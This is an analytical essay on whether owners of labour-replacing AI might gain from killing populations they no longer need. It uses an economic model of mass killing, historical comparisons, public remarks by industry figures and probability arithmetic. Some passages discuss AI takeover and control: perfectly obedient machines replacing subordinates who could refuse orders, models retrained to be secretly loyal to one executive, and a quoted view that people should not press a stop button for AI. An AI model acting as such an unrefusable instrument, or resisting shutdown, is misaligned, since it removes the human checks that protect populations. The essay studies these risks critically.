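Hatred is the obvious explanation for mass killing. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner wanted to know whether cold calculation could also explain it, and built a model in which rulers care only about money. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, published the final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*. In the 2010 version, two groups share a country, one of them holds power, and events unfold in three stages:

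1. The group out of power decides whether to rebel, which has a fixed cost.
2. If it rebels, both groups choose how much to spend on fighting. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.
3. The winner divides the state's income between the groups and decides how many members of the other group to kill. If nobody rebelled, the existing rulers make the same decisions.

The state's income comes from taxes on people's work and from natural resources such as oil, which take hardly any workers to extract. Let *N* be the population, *b* what each person produces, *t* the tax rate and *E* the income from resources. The winner would like to keep everything, but the threat of another rebellion, a commitment to democracy or pressure from abroad forces it to share. Let λ, a number from 0 to 1, measure the strength of these constraints. At 1, the losers receive an equal share per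 person, and at 0 they receive nothing.

A living member of the losing group pays *tb* in tax and receives λ(*tb* + *E*/*N*). Killing the whole group therefore makes the winners richer if

λ(*tb* + *E*/*N*) > *tb*.

Equivalently, λ is larger than the share of the state's income that comes from taxing work. The left side is what the victims would have claimed, and the right side is what their labour would have contributed.

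Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 10 million people, of whom 6 million belong to the ruling group. Everyone pays $1,000 in tax, and λ is 0.8. The ruling group's share of state income, in billions of dollars, is then:

| Income from resources | Kills nobody | Kills 1 million | Kills all 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.48 | 7.33 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 8.84 | 8.80 | 9.00 |
| 30 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 36.0 |

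In the first row, the rulers gain more from people's taxes than they would save in resources by killing them. In the last row, the rulers gain $8.8 billion by killing everyone else. In the middle row, killing a million people makes the rulers poorer but killing all four million makes them richer, because the first killings leave fewer people to share the oil money and each survivor can claim more of it. In the model, rulers therefore kill either nobody or as many people as they can.

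If foreign powers could be relied on to step in before 2 million people had died, the rulers in the middle row would do best to kill nobody. But if foreign powers demand fairer sharing instead, they may provoke the killing, even though fairer sharing can prevent a war by making rebellion less attractive. With λ at 0.5, the rulers in that row would keep $10.4 billion by letting everyone live, and would lose money by killing. The demand for a λ of 0.8 makes killing profitable.

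Esteban and colleagues see this pattern in Darfur, a region of Sudan where government-backed militias killed between 70,000 and 400,000 people from 2003 onwards. Sudan was earning more from oil, peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections, and it was becoming clear that other countries would hesitate to intervene. These facts fit the model well, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a brutal government was putting down a revolt.

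The model's assumptions are severe. Nobody in it has a conscience, each group acts as one person, and expelling people counts the same as killing them. In the model, an extra billion dollars is also worth as much to a ruler who already has a hundred billion as to one who has none.

### The evidence from oil

To test the model, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner used data on countries around the world from 1960 to 2007 to examine whether mass killing was more likely where oil made up more of the economy. They accounted for national income, democracy, ethnic divisions, trade and civil war, and in most versions for whether a mass killing was already under way the year before. More oil was associated with a higher risk in every version that included it, and the estimated effect was three to four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2015 article reports that the final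 results also confirm a role for oil, gas and diamonds.

The 2010 paper doesn't convert the oil effect into percentage points, but some of its other results are easier to interpret. In the versions of the analysis that control for killing in the previous year, a civil war multiplied the odds of mass killing by 7 to 23, and a military officer leading the government multiplied them by 2 to 5. Democracy seemed to protect people in the simplest version, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between countries.

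They also compared ethnic minorities with one another, using 657 observations from 1996 to 2000. A minority with oil or gas beneath half its territory had about 2.7 to 4.5 times the odds of suffering an army massacre as a minority with none. Each step on a scale of economic disadvantage roughly doubled the odds. The model predicts this pattern, since these people live on valuable land and pay little tax. But the fit statistics imply that only about a dozen of the 657 observations included a massacre, so the true multiples could be very different.

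The claim that pressure for fairness provokes killing has much weaker support. Moves towards democracy had no clear effect on mass killing. They were associated with more refugees, which the researchers count as support for the model because rulers can expel people instead of killing them. But a one-point rise on a 21-point democracy scale was associated with only 260 to 480 more refugees, compared with at least 25,000 for a civil war.

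### Why the Spartans kept the helots

In ancient Sparta, a small class of citizens lived off the work of the helots, a subject population who farmed the land and greatly outnumbered them. The Spartans feared the helots and treated them very cruelly. An institution called the *krypteia* sent young Spartans out to murder helots, and according to Brewminate, the historians Paul Cartledge and Nino Luraghi both see it as a means of control. Thucydides writes that the Spartans once invited the helots who had served best in war to come forward for their freedom, chose about 2,000 of them, and secretly killed them all.

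That would count as a mass killing under the Early Warning Project's definition. But the Spartans did not want to be rid of the helots, because without them Sparta would have had no food. Sparta lost Messenia and most of its helots around 370 BC, and never recovered as a great power. In the model's terms, the helots' claim on Sparta's income was close to zero, but nearly all of that income came from labour, so killing them all would have been ruinous.

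Sparta's need for the helots protected them from extermination but not from murder. A dataset of mass killings includes both, and many of the governments in it were terrorising people they intended to keep ruling.

### If machines did the work

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner wrote about oil and civil war, and did not consider what would happen to the helots' protection if machines took over the farming. Applying their model to automation is therefore an inference.

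In the model, income from machines would work much like income from oil. If people's labour became worthless, *tb* would fall to zero and the condition for killing would become λ*E*/*N* > 0, so rulers would gain from killing whenever the victims could claim any share of the income. If the country in the example earned $100 billion a year from machines and nothing from work, and λ stayed at 0.8, its rulers would gain $32 billion a year by killing the other 4 million people.

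This supports the elimination scenario less strongly than it appears to, because the rulers' motive for killing is the victims' claim to a share, and automation could destroy that claim too. If λ fell to 0.01, the gain from killing would shrink to $0.4 billion. At zero there would be no gain, because people who can neither rebel nor enforce a share cost the rulers nothing. They might still die of neglect, even if no one ordered them killed.

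As when fear is the motive, the dangerous period comes when people's work has lost its value but they still have claims on the government. A government might no longer need its citizens' taxes but still owe them pensions and benefits and fear a revolt. How long this period would last depends on how long machines take to replace soldiers and police after replacing office workers and farmers.

Even then, the model oddly allows rulers to be forced to share their income while remaining free to kill until foreigners intervene. That may describe Sudan in 2003. But courts and voters who can force a government to pay pensions can presumably also stop it from killing its citizens, and where they can, a high λ is a sign of safety.

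The Gulf monarchies are a useful check on the formula. In Kuwait, oil pays for most of what the government does, foreigners do much of the work, and citizens have a strong claim on the money. According to the formula, Kuwait's rulers should be tempted to get rid of Kuwaitis. Instead, the rulers give citizens jobs, housing and free health care. They may need the citizens' loyalty, feel some kinship with them, or care little about a further billion dollars. The model omits the last two explanations, and both could also restrain the owners of an automated economy.

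The elimination scenario also differs from the model in that the killers may be a tiny minority, whereas in the model, when only one group would kill if it held power, it is always the larger one. If only 10,000 people ruled the country in the middle row of the table, they would have to kill all but about 2,000 of the other 9.99 million before they profited, and would probably attract attention long before that. As labour's value approached zero, this obstacle would disappear and even a few killings would be profitable.

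### Which past cases count?

How relevant a base rate is depends on the cases used to calculate it. Someone who thinks of AI companies as ordinary institutions in ordinary countries will look at all states, while someone impressed by the oil results will look at resource-rich autocracies. Two other comparisons are closer to the idea of an unneeded population, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

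One comparison is with settler colonies that wanted land but not labour. British settlers in Tasmania wanted sheep pasture and had convicts to do the work. Within about thirty years of their arrival in 1803, killing and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to perhaps two hundred. Esteban and colleagues think their model could also explain the destruction of Native American peoples, whose presence kept the United States from using the land in ways it found more profitable. They quote Thomas Jefferson's warning that a tribe that forced Americans into war would be "exterminated, or driven beyond the Mississippi".

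German South West Africa, now Namibia, shows that the need for labour can give those in power a reason not to destroy a population, but can't be relied on to stop them. In 1904 General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found within the colony's borders and to drive out the women and children. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had opposed exterminating the Herero, partly because the colony needed them as workers and cattle herders. The German government withdrew the order after about two months and put the survivors to forced labour. By then the army had driven thousands into the desert to die, and historians estimate that as many as 80% of the Herero died between 1904 and 1908.

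The other comparison is with pensioners in rich democracies, who do little paid work, cost a great deal, and couldn't defeat an army. About 25 rich democracies over 60 years make 1,500 country-years, and no government set out to kill its pensioners in any of them. This doesn't prove the risk is zero, because a risk of 0.2% a year in each country would still produce no cases about one time in twenty. Over fifty years, that risk would add up to almost 10% for each country.

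But pensioners have some power. They have votes, property and children who would object, and most younger people expect to become pensioners themselves. The case of disabled people in Nazi Germany is more worrying. In 1940 and 1941 the government gassed about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes, after years of propaganda about what such people cost the nation. Public protest helped end the gassing programme, though staff went on killing patients by other means. Germany had been a democracy until 1933, so a country in the safe class may not stay there.

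The rough chances of a mass killing with at least 1,000 victims over fifty years, assuming that the yearly risk never changes, are as follows:

| Reference class | Chance over 50 years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 33–51% | 0.8% or 1.4% a year |
| Resource-rich autocracies | Over 90% for the worst | Chad and Sudan each had a risk above 10% over two years |
| Settler colonies that wanted land | Perhaps more than half | A guess; the modern datasets start too late |
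| Rich democracies with many pensioners | 0–10% | No government killing of pensioners in about 1,500 country-years |

The figure for autocracies describes an extreme case. Iran, Iraq, Russia and Angola are also in the top 30 for 2025–26, but Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait are not. The figure for settler colonies is probably too high, because people remember the frontiers where settlers wiped out the inhabitants better than those where the two sides made a treaty. The figure for democracies covers only killings of pensioners, a much narrower category than the killings of any group covered in the first row.

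The choice of reference class can move the answer from near zero to near certainty, and further historical research won't settle which class is right, because the choice depends on the same questions that people are arguing about. Someone who compares the owners of AI with settlers in Tasmania assumes that the owners will have overwhelming force, want something other people are using, and see those people as outsiders. If they instead compare everyone else with pensioners, they assume that votes and courts will still work. Either way, they have taken a position on several of the six premises of the elimination argument before counting any historical cases.

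Someone unsure which comparison fits can give each one a weight. Suppose the chance of a mass killing is 50% if the future resembles a settler colony and 1% if it resembles a democracy with pensioners. Giving the settler comparison a weight of 10% makes the overall chance about 6%, while a weight of 90% makes it about 45%. Two people could agree about everything that happened in Tasmania and still differ by that much, so they would do better to argue about whether courts could restrain a company with its own army than about the history.

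All these figures are for a thousand deaths or more, which is far short of eliminating a population. Governments have destroyed most of a minority, as Germany did with the Jews of occupied Europe and Rwanda's government did with the Tutsi in 1994. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved about a fifth, perhaps a quarter, of all Cambodians. But nobody has killed most of humanity. The Second World War, the deadliest event in modern history, killed about 3% of the people then alive.

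No ruler has tried to kill most of humanity, but that is weak evidence about what someone would do if they needed nobody and had no rival to fear. Past rulers could not have done it and gone on living comfortably, because they needed farmers, soldiers and trading partners, and since the 1950s an all-out nuclear attack would probably have brought a nuclear reply. A shortage of willing killers was not the only thing that held them back. In Rwanda, perhaps 200,000 people took part in the genocide, many of them with machetes, so the organisers did not need robots to find enough killers.

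The closest thing to a test was the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Several prominent people suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but the government decided against it. This is some evidence that a state with a decisive weapon may hold back. But the American stockpile was small at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response, and the United States had nothing to gain from wiping out the Soviet population.

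## What is known about the intentions of people who control AI?

No past ruler had machines that could replace both workers and soldiers, so people who argue about the elimination scenario often look at the present owners of AI and ask what they want. Some of what they find is startling. One billionaire hesitated when an interviewer asked whether humanity should survive, and another reportedly said that human extinction would be fine if AI outlived us. Commentators often treat such remarks as signs of a single attitude, but they could express any of four, and different evidence counts for each:

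- **Wanting people dead.** The best evidence would be an order, a plan, or a purchase that makes sense only as preparation for killing. An open admission would count heavily because it would cost the speaker so much. A denial counts for little, since a murderer would deny it too.
- **Accepting replacement by machines.** People's own words are fairly good evidence here, because few would pretend to hold such an unpopular view. It matters whether they expect living people to die, and whether anyone could refuse.
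- **Indifference.** Almost nobody admits to this. The evidence is what people do when protecting others would cost them money or time.
- **Goodwill.** Promises are weak evidence. Money already given away is better, as is support for a law that would bind the person supporting it.

Only the first attitude is itself a motive for killing. But someone indifferent might kill people who got in the way, and someone who welcomes replacement might kill if people resisted it.

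### What Thiel, Page and Musk have said

In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, a technology investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir, whether he "would prefer the human race to endure". Thiel said "Uh", then that he didn't know. When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel replied that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said "Yes". He added that he wanted technology to transform people's hearts, minds and whole bodies. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reproduces the exchange.

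Thiel's hesitation makes sense if he wasn't sure whether "the human race" included the immortal beings he hopes people will become. It is poor evidence of a wish to kill, because a man hiding such a plan would have had good reason to say yes at once. Torres, a philosopher and critic of these ideas, compares Thiel's vision to twentieth-century eugenics. The comparison would be strong if Thiel wanted to force the change on people, but he didn't say that to Douthat. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* concedes that Thiel said nothing "overtly monstrous" and objects instead to how such a powerful man handled such serious questions, which is closer to a charge of indifference than of intent to harm.

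Thiel was an early funder of MIRI, an institute that works on preventing AI from killing everyone, but he has apparently not been active in those circles for about a decade, according to the LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. He now seems more afraid of the people who would restrain technology. In lectures on the Antichrist that he has given since September 2025, he warns of a ruler who gains power by promising to protect people from technological catastrophe (Fortune, 2026). Someone who believes this will probably oppose strict laws on AI, whether or not he cares about the people those laws would protect.

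In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Page's views matter because he and Sergey Brin together have held most of the votes at Google's parent company.

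Musk had reasons to tell the story this way. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*), and his case relied on his having founded OpenAI to protect the public. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". Accounts disagree about when the argument happened. Fortune (2023), summarising Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, says the two men quarrelled at a birthday party in 2013, while IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* places the insult at Musk's birthday party in 2015. They may have had the argument more than once.

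The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue, wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page considered digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people left digital minds free. So there is fairly good evidence that Page welcomed digital life. But only Musk's account supports the claim that Page would have accepted everyone's death, and even in that account Page doesn't propose to kill anybody.

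Musk's position has become harder to distinguish from the one he attributes to Page. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk was still warning about AI's dangers.

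Later that month, Musk told Isaacson that he couldn't see humans staying in control once there was a million times more digital intelligence than biological, and that he hoped AI would be nice to us, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*. The Croatian newspaper Večernji list reports that he compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees in an interview with *The Economist*. He added that even if there were a button to stop AI, people probably shouldn't press it.

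That last remark should worry anyone who wants AI companies to be careful. But by hoping AI will be nice to "us", he includes himself among the people whose fate depends on it, whereas in the elimination scenario the owners are firmly in control. His remarks are evidence about the risk of losing control and about how hard he would try to prevent it.

Others in the industry sound resigned too. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company says that permanent rule by a superintelligence is not his preferred outcome, but he sees no alternative once one exists. His greatest fear is that everyone will die.

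### People who want a successor

A small movement openly wants AI to take humanity's place. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from Vox that describes successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct as a result.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession by AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He thinks we should be proud of it. He argued that nobody can enforce a common decision, because no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole. In his view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

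Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, but the last, that the most intelligent beings gain power, is questionable. The cleverest people do not run most countries, and intelligence is only one of the things that win power. Patel objected instead to taking pride in AI successors. Sutton had suggested that we could choose to see AI as our offspring, and Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, so kinship with our successors is no reason to trust them with power.

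Sutton also said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", which makes it hard to accuse him of wanting anyone killed. But Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him saying that AI might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. These positions conflict if most people want to stay in charge, because a change isn't voluntary if the people it affects are not supposed to resist it.

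Torres argues that advocates of an AI-run utopia have hardly considered how the handover would happen when almost nobody wants it, and that the attempt might lead to war. Torres claims that approximately everyone is opposed, without citing a survey, but a war could start even if fewer people were. A person who accepts replacement in theory may one day have to choose between abandoning the project and using force, and current statements don't show which they would choose.

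The successionists also seem to have little power so far. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella holds symposiums on building a "worthy successor", an AI that people would "gladly prefer" to have determine the future of life. About 100 guests came to the one in San Francisco in June 2025, according to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Futurism reports that Faggella said the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes a later event where a former congressman said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him he was brave to enter the room. A *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls the view "a niche position" that has some influential believers.

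Faggella told Wired that the big AI companies know AI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to talk about it. He may be right that they would keep quiet. But if we would expect the same silence from people who have never considered the idea, we can't use it to determine whether the companies agree with him.

Critics who define extinction broadly count many more people as favouring it. In the same article on successionism, Torres argues that many who reject the label still want our species to be replaced by "posthumans", including people alive today who upload their minds or merge with machines. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes a similar argument about Altman, who wrote in 2017 that humanity could either be a bootloader for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. The article takes merging to mean uploading, which it counts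 as extinction. But Altman's examples of a merge included everybody becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which would not be extinction. He has also said he would love to have his brain uploaded. Whether an uploaded Altman would still be human, or still be Altman, is a philosophical question, but someone who hopes to live forever as software along with everyone else does not want people dead.

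### Pledges and promised incomes

The same people also promise to look after everyone. In April 2026 Musk called for the US government to send out cheques for a "universal high income". *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you* (Straight Arrow News) describes this as going beyond subsistence. In September he said at the White House that such an income was the most likely outcome of AI, according to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Straight Arrow News article also describes Altman's idea for sharing out AI's output, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. If companies produced 20 quintillion tokens a year and 40% went to the public in equal shares, each of 8 billion people would get a billion tokens.

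According to *Έλον Μασκ*, a Greek report from enikos.gr, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would automatically give citizens a share in AI companies, along with higher business taxes and a special tax on companies that replace workers with AI. The report also lists opponents within the industry's circle. Marc Andreessen thinks a universal income would weaken people's motivation, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, considers the idea unrealistic, but a person could hold either view and still wish people well.

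Some of these proposals are better evidence of goodwill than others. Musk's would cost him little, because the government would send the cheques and he expects robots to produce enough to prevent inflation. Labour advocates quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* objected that he assumes the owners of AI will share the abundance. OpenAI's proposal is better evidence because it would take money from OpenAI, and it would be better still if the company fought for it in Congress. Once a wealth fund exists, people also don't have to rely on anyone's kindness, as they would with a promise, provided courts can still enforce their claims.

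Gifts are better evidence of intentions than proposals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had promised 80% of theirs. Most of that money has not yet been given. In 2012 Musk signed the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires to donate at least half their fortunes. But Roytburg reports that his foundation has failed for four years in a row to give away the 5% of its assets that the law requires. That is a reason to doubt his generosity, but a lack of generosity is very different from wanting people dead.

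### Would slight generosity be enough?

Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* argues that even a little generosity would be plenty. It is aimed at well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about ending up in a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks AI will most likely bring either total annihilation or unlimited wealth for everyone, with only a "tiny shoreline" of possible futures where a few oligarchs capture everything. Even in those futures, he writes, people will be fine, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% and the worst that could happen is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

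The joke's arithmetic is sound. Suppose AI makes the world economy a hundred times larger, ten people own all of it in equal shares, and nine of them give nothing. If the tenth gives away 10% of their income, that is 1% of the total, or as much as the whole world produces now. Divided equally, it comes to about $14,000 a year for every person alive.

One objection is that the donor has to remain rich and in control, and the other nine have to allow the donation. Someone who makes a pledge while they have ordinary rivals and a reputation to protect may not keep it through twenty years of unchecked power. People who live on gifts can also lose them. Alexander gives no argument for his claim that the shoreline is tiny. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who expect the powerful to stop investing in people once AI does the work, would presumably call it much wider.

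The argument is also about poverty, not murder. One generous owner is enough to feed everybody, but if machines do the killing, one murderous owner may be enough to kill everybody. If each of ten owners independently has a 50% chance of being generous and a 1% chance of being murderous, it is almost certain that at least one is generous, but there is still a roughly 10% chance that at least one is murderous. People's survival would then depend on whether the generous owners would use force to protect them, and a pledge to charity is little evidence of that.

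### Bunkers

Another much-quoted piece of evidence comes from *Survival of the Richest* (Rushkoff, 2018), in which the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff recalls being paid about half his annual salary to speak at a luxury resort to five very wealthy men from the hedge fund world. One of them, the head of a brokerage, had almost finished building a bunker and asked how he could keep authority over his security force after "the event", meaning whatever disaster brought society down. For the rest of the hour, the men discussed locking up the food with combinations only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or using robots instead.

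Rushkoff describes fear, although the article's subtitle says the wealthy are "plotting to leave us behind". The men expected a catastrophe they could not prevent and wanted to survive it. None of them talked about causing one, and they didn't run AI companies. They are also a poor sample of the rich, because there were only five of them and they had hired a speaker on the future.

But the story is relevant to one premise of the elimination argument. The men understood that they would depend on guards who could refuse their orders or choose another leader, and they saw robots as a possible solution. Frightened people may therefore build a force that can't disobey them, even if they wish nobody harm, and someone else may later inherit it.

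### Surveys, psychopaths and fanatics

Surveys can show how common an attitude is among technology executives, which anecdotes about a few famous men can't. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives of American technology companies. Unusually for rich people, these entrepreneurs supported redistribution, including higher taxes on people like themselves, though they opposed much regulation of business. People who are willing to be taxed for strangers' health care probably don't want those strangers to die.

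The survey took place years before the present AI boom, and most of the respondents ran companies far too small to threaten anyone. It also asked about policies in a world where governments could still tax the rich. In *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) analysed tweets and statements on philanthropic websites by people on a *Forbes* list of the 100 richest in technology. They found a strong belief in merit and frequent promises to make the world a better place, though other very rich people made such promises just as often. The group's attitude to democracy was contradictory. Because these were public statements, they are better evidence of how the tech elite wish to appear than of what they want.

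Psychologists have tried to measure psychopathy, which is closer to malice and combines traits such as callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. A meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) put its prevalence among adults at 4.5% across all methods, but at only 1.2% in studies that used the Hare checklist, the standard clinical instrument. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the test used, it is not a firm basis for any calculation.

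Executives may score higher on the psychopathy checklist. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed 203 managers and professionals whom companies had picked for development programmes, and eight of them, about 4%, passed the usual threshold. With so few cases, the true rate in such a group could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and the companies had volunteered rather than being chosen at random. A later meta-analysis by Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) found that psychopathic traits were only very weakly related to becoming a leader. These figures suggest that ten powerful people could easily include one with little conscience, but they don't establish how likely that person is to want a massacre, and most psychopaths never kill anyone.

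In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that the rare people with malevolent intentions matter most. They define malevolence by psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism (cold manipulation) and sadism, traits that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had to a high degree. Such people want power more than most and have fewer scruples about how they get it, so they may be much more common among dictators than in the general population. Advanced AI could then help them stay in power indefinitely. The diagnoses come from biographies, and biographers who know about a dictator's atrocities will tend to find cruelty in his childhood. But the argument that malevolent people are more likely to gain power is plausible even if some of the diagnoses are wrong.

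In more recent work, Althaus and other co-authors add ideological fanaticism, which combines absolute certainty, a division of the world into good and evil, and a readiness to use violence. A fanatic may be kind to friends and feel no pleasure in cruelty, so a test for psychopathy would miss them. Althaus and his co-authors think the Holocaust and Stalin's purges might not have happened without fanaticism, though they accept that instability, inequality and power struggles also contributed.

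One can reply that ideology played a smaller part in the Mongol conquests and European colonialism, which killed enormous numbers of people because the conquerors were stronger and stood to gain. If so, screening leaders for bad character would offer limited protection, and spreading power more widely would offer more. But character still matters among people with the same power. Leopold II's personal rule over the Congo was brutal enough, even by the standards of colonial Africa, to cause an international outcry.

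A useful test of the successionists is whether they are fanatics. A successionist would be very dangerous if they were certain that machines are morally superior, regarded everyone who disagreed as a bigot, and would use force to bring about the handover. Sutton appears to be certain, but he explicitly rejects forcing change on people.

### If one in a hundred wanted to kill

Suppose ten people each control enough AI to kill a population, and each independently has a 1% chance of wanting to. The chance that none of them wants to is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If each position changes hands every ten years, fifty people will hold these positions over fifty years, and the chance that at least one of them wants to kill a population rises to 39%, the same as if fifty people held such positions at once.

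This assumes that one person can act alone. If it takes two of the ten, we have to subtract the probability that exactly one wants to kill, which is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9, or about 9.1%. That leaves 0.43%. The results are quite different if the ten aren't independent, perhaps because they share an ideology. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, a 1% chance that all ten want to kill and a 99% chance that none do.

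| How many must want it | Ten independent people | Ten people who think alike |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.6% | 1% |
| Two | 0.43% | 1% |
| Three | 0.011% | 1% |

If ten people control AI and any one of them could cause catastrophic harm alone, it is safer for them to think alike, because an outlier is less likely. If several of them would have to agree, it is much safer for them to think independently. Requiring two or three people to approve any use of force therefore protects well against one person who wants to cause harm, but hardly at all if the approvers share the beliefs that motivate it.

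The risk also depends on whether the people who carry out orders obey. Suppose any one of the ten can give the order, but it succeeds only if five subordinates all obey, and each has a 50% chance of refusing. The order then succeeds one time in 32, and the overall risk falls from 9.6% to about 0.3%. If machines that always obey replace the subordinates, the risk returns to 9.6%. Real subordinates don't decide independently, and some are willing to kill, so 0.3% is probably too low given the same starting figures.

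At present, the owners of AI need other people's cooperation. A chief executive who wanted a company's models to be secretly loyal to him would need skilled engineers to retrain them, and any of those engineers could tell a journalist or the government. But the staff might be easier to persuade than this suggests if the change looked innocent or they stood to gain.

The 1% figure is still invented, and the psychopathy figures can't replace it because they measure personality, not intentions. If the true figure were one in 10,000, the chance that at least one of the ten people was murderous would be about 0.1%.

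### A forecast is not an accusation

The elimination scenario is a forecast about what someone may want once they no longer need other people. It could come true even if everybody who runs an AI company today is kind, since they may change or lose control to someone worse. A depopulation conspiracy theory, by contrast, claims that powerful people already have a secret plan to kill much of humanity. Evidence about future incentives can't establish that such a plan exists, and the forecast could still be right if there is no plan today.

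Commentators' headlines can present acceptance of human extinction as a desire for it. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* says in its opening paragraph only that some industry figures are "pretty okay with" humanity being replaced or wiped out, so "hoping" is wrong. "Secretly" is also wrong, because the article is about views that people have expressed openly. The New American's *The Tech Giants Whose GOAL Is Human Extinction* treats talk of a superior posthuman species as a plan to eliminate humans.

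Something similar happened to Bill Gates after he said in a 2010 talk that better vaccines, health care and reproductive services could lower population growth by perhaps 10 or 15%. Conspiracy theorists took this as a confession that he meant to kill people with vaccines. But Gates was relying on the well-known pattern that parents tend to have fewer children when they expect them to survive.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to dismiss conspiracy theories as a class. Generalists think the whole class deserves suspicion. Quassim Cassam, for example, argues in *Conspiracy Theories* (2019) that such theories are mainly political propaganda and are unlikely to be true. Particularists such as Charles Pigden and M R. X. Dentith reply that people in power often do conspire, so we have to judge each theory on its evidence. History supports them to some extent, since in January 1942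 fifteen Nazi officials met in secret at Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews.

The generalists can point out that nobody has time to investigate every accusation, and that depopulation theories have a very poor record. A reasonable compromise is to base a theory's starting probability on its type, then adjust it for specific evidence. A leaked order would outweigh the poor record of similar theories, but a pause in an interview would not.

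Brian Keeley suggested a more precise reason for suspicion in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999). As evidence against a conspiracy theory accumulates, its defenders have to suppose that more and more people are lying. David Robert Grimes (2016) tried to quantify this, using three real conspiracies that were exposed. He estimated that a plot can involve at most about 1,000 people if its chance of exposure over ten years is to be no more than 5%. His data could not include conspiracies that were never discovered, so he may have overestimated how quickly secrets get out. Even so, a plot to poison the world through vaccines would need far more than 1,000 doctors, chemists and officials.

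This objection is much stronger against a present plot than a future one. At Grimes's rate, ten people could keep a secret for ten years with only about a 0.04% chance of exposure. If machines did the work that now needs thousands of accomplices, expecting somebody to talk would no longer be reasonable.

For now, a good deal of information about the intentions of people who control AI becomes public. Emails released through the Musk lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders worried in 2017 that the company's structure might let Musk become a dictator through AI. The Anthropic chat that *New York Times* reporters saw in September 2026 was about fear of extinction. These disclosures show people who are afraid of AI and of one another, though they might well not have revealed a plan for a massacre if anyone at these companies had one.

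## What makes an extreme scenario seem more or less likely than it is?

Trends, history and the remarks of billionaires don't settle how likely a catastrophic scenario is, so people's estimates also depend on how they hear about it and from whom. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1970s. Most of their experiments were about floods, elections, prices and electric shocks, so applying the results to AI is an inference. Some of the effects make people too quick to believe a scenario, and others too quick to dismiss it.

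### Details and motives

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students how likely various events were in the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Some students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. These averages can't both be right, because every such flood in California is also a flood in North America.

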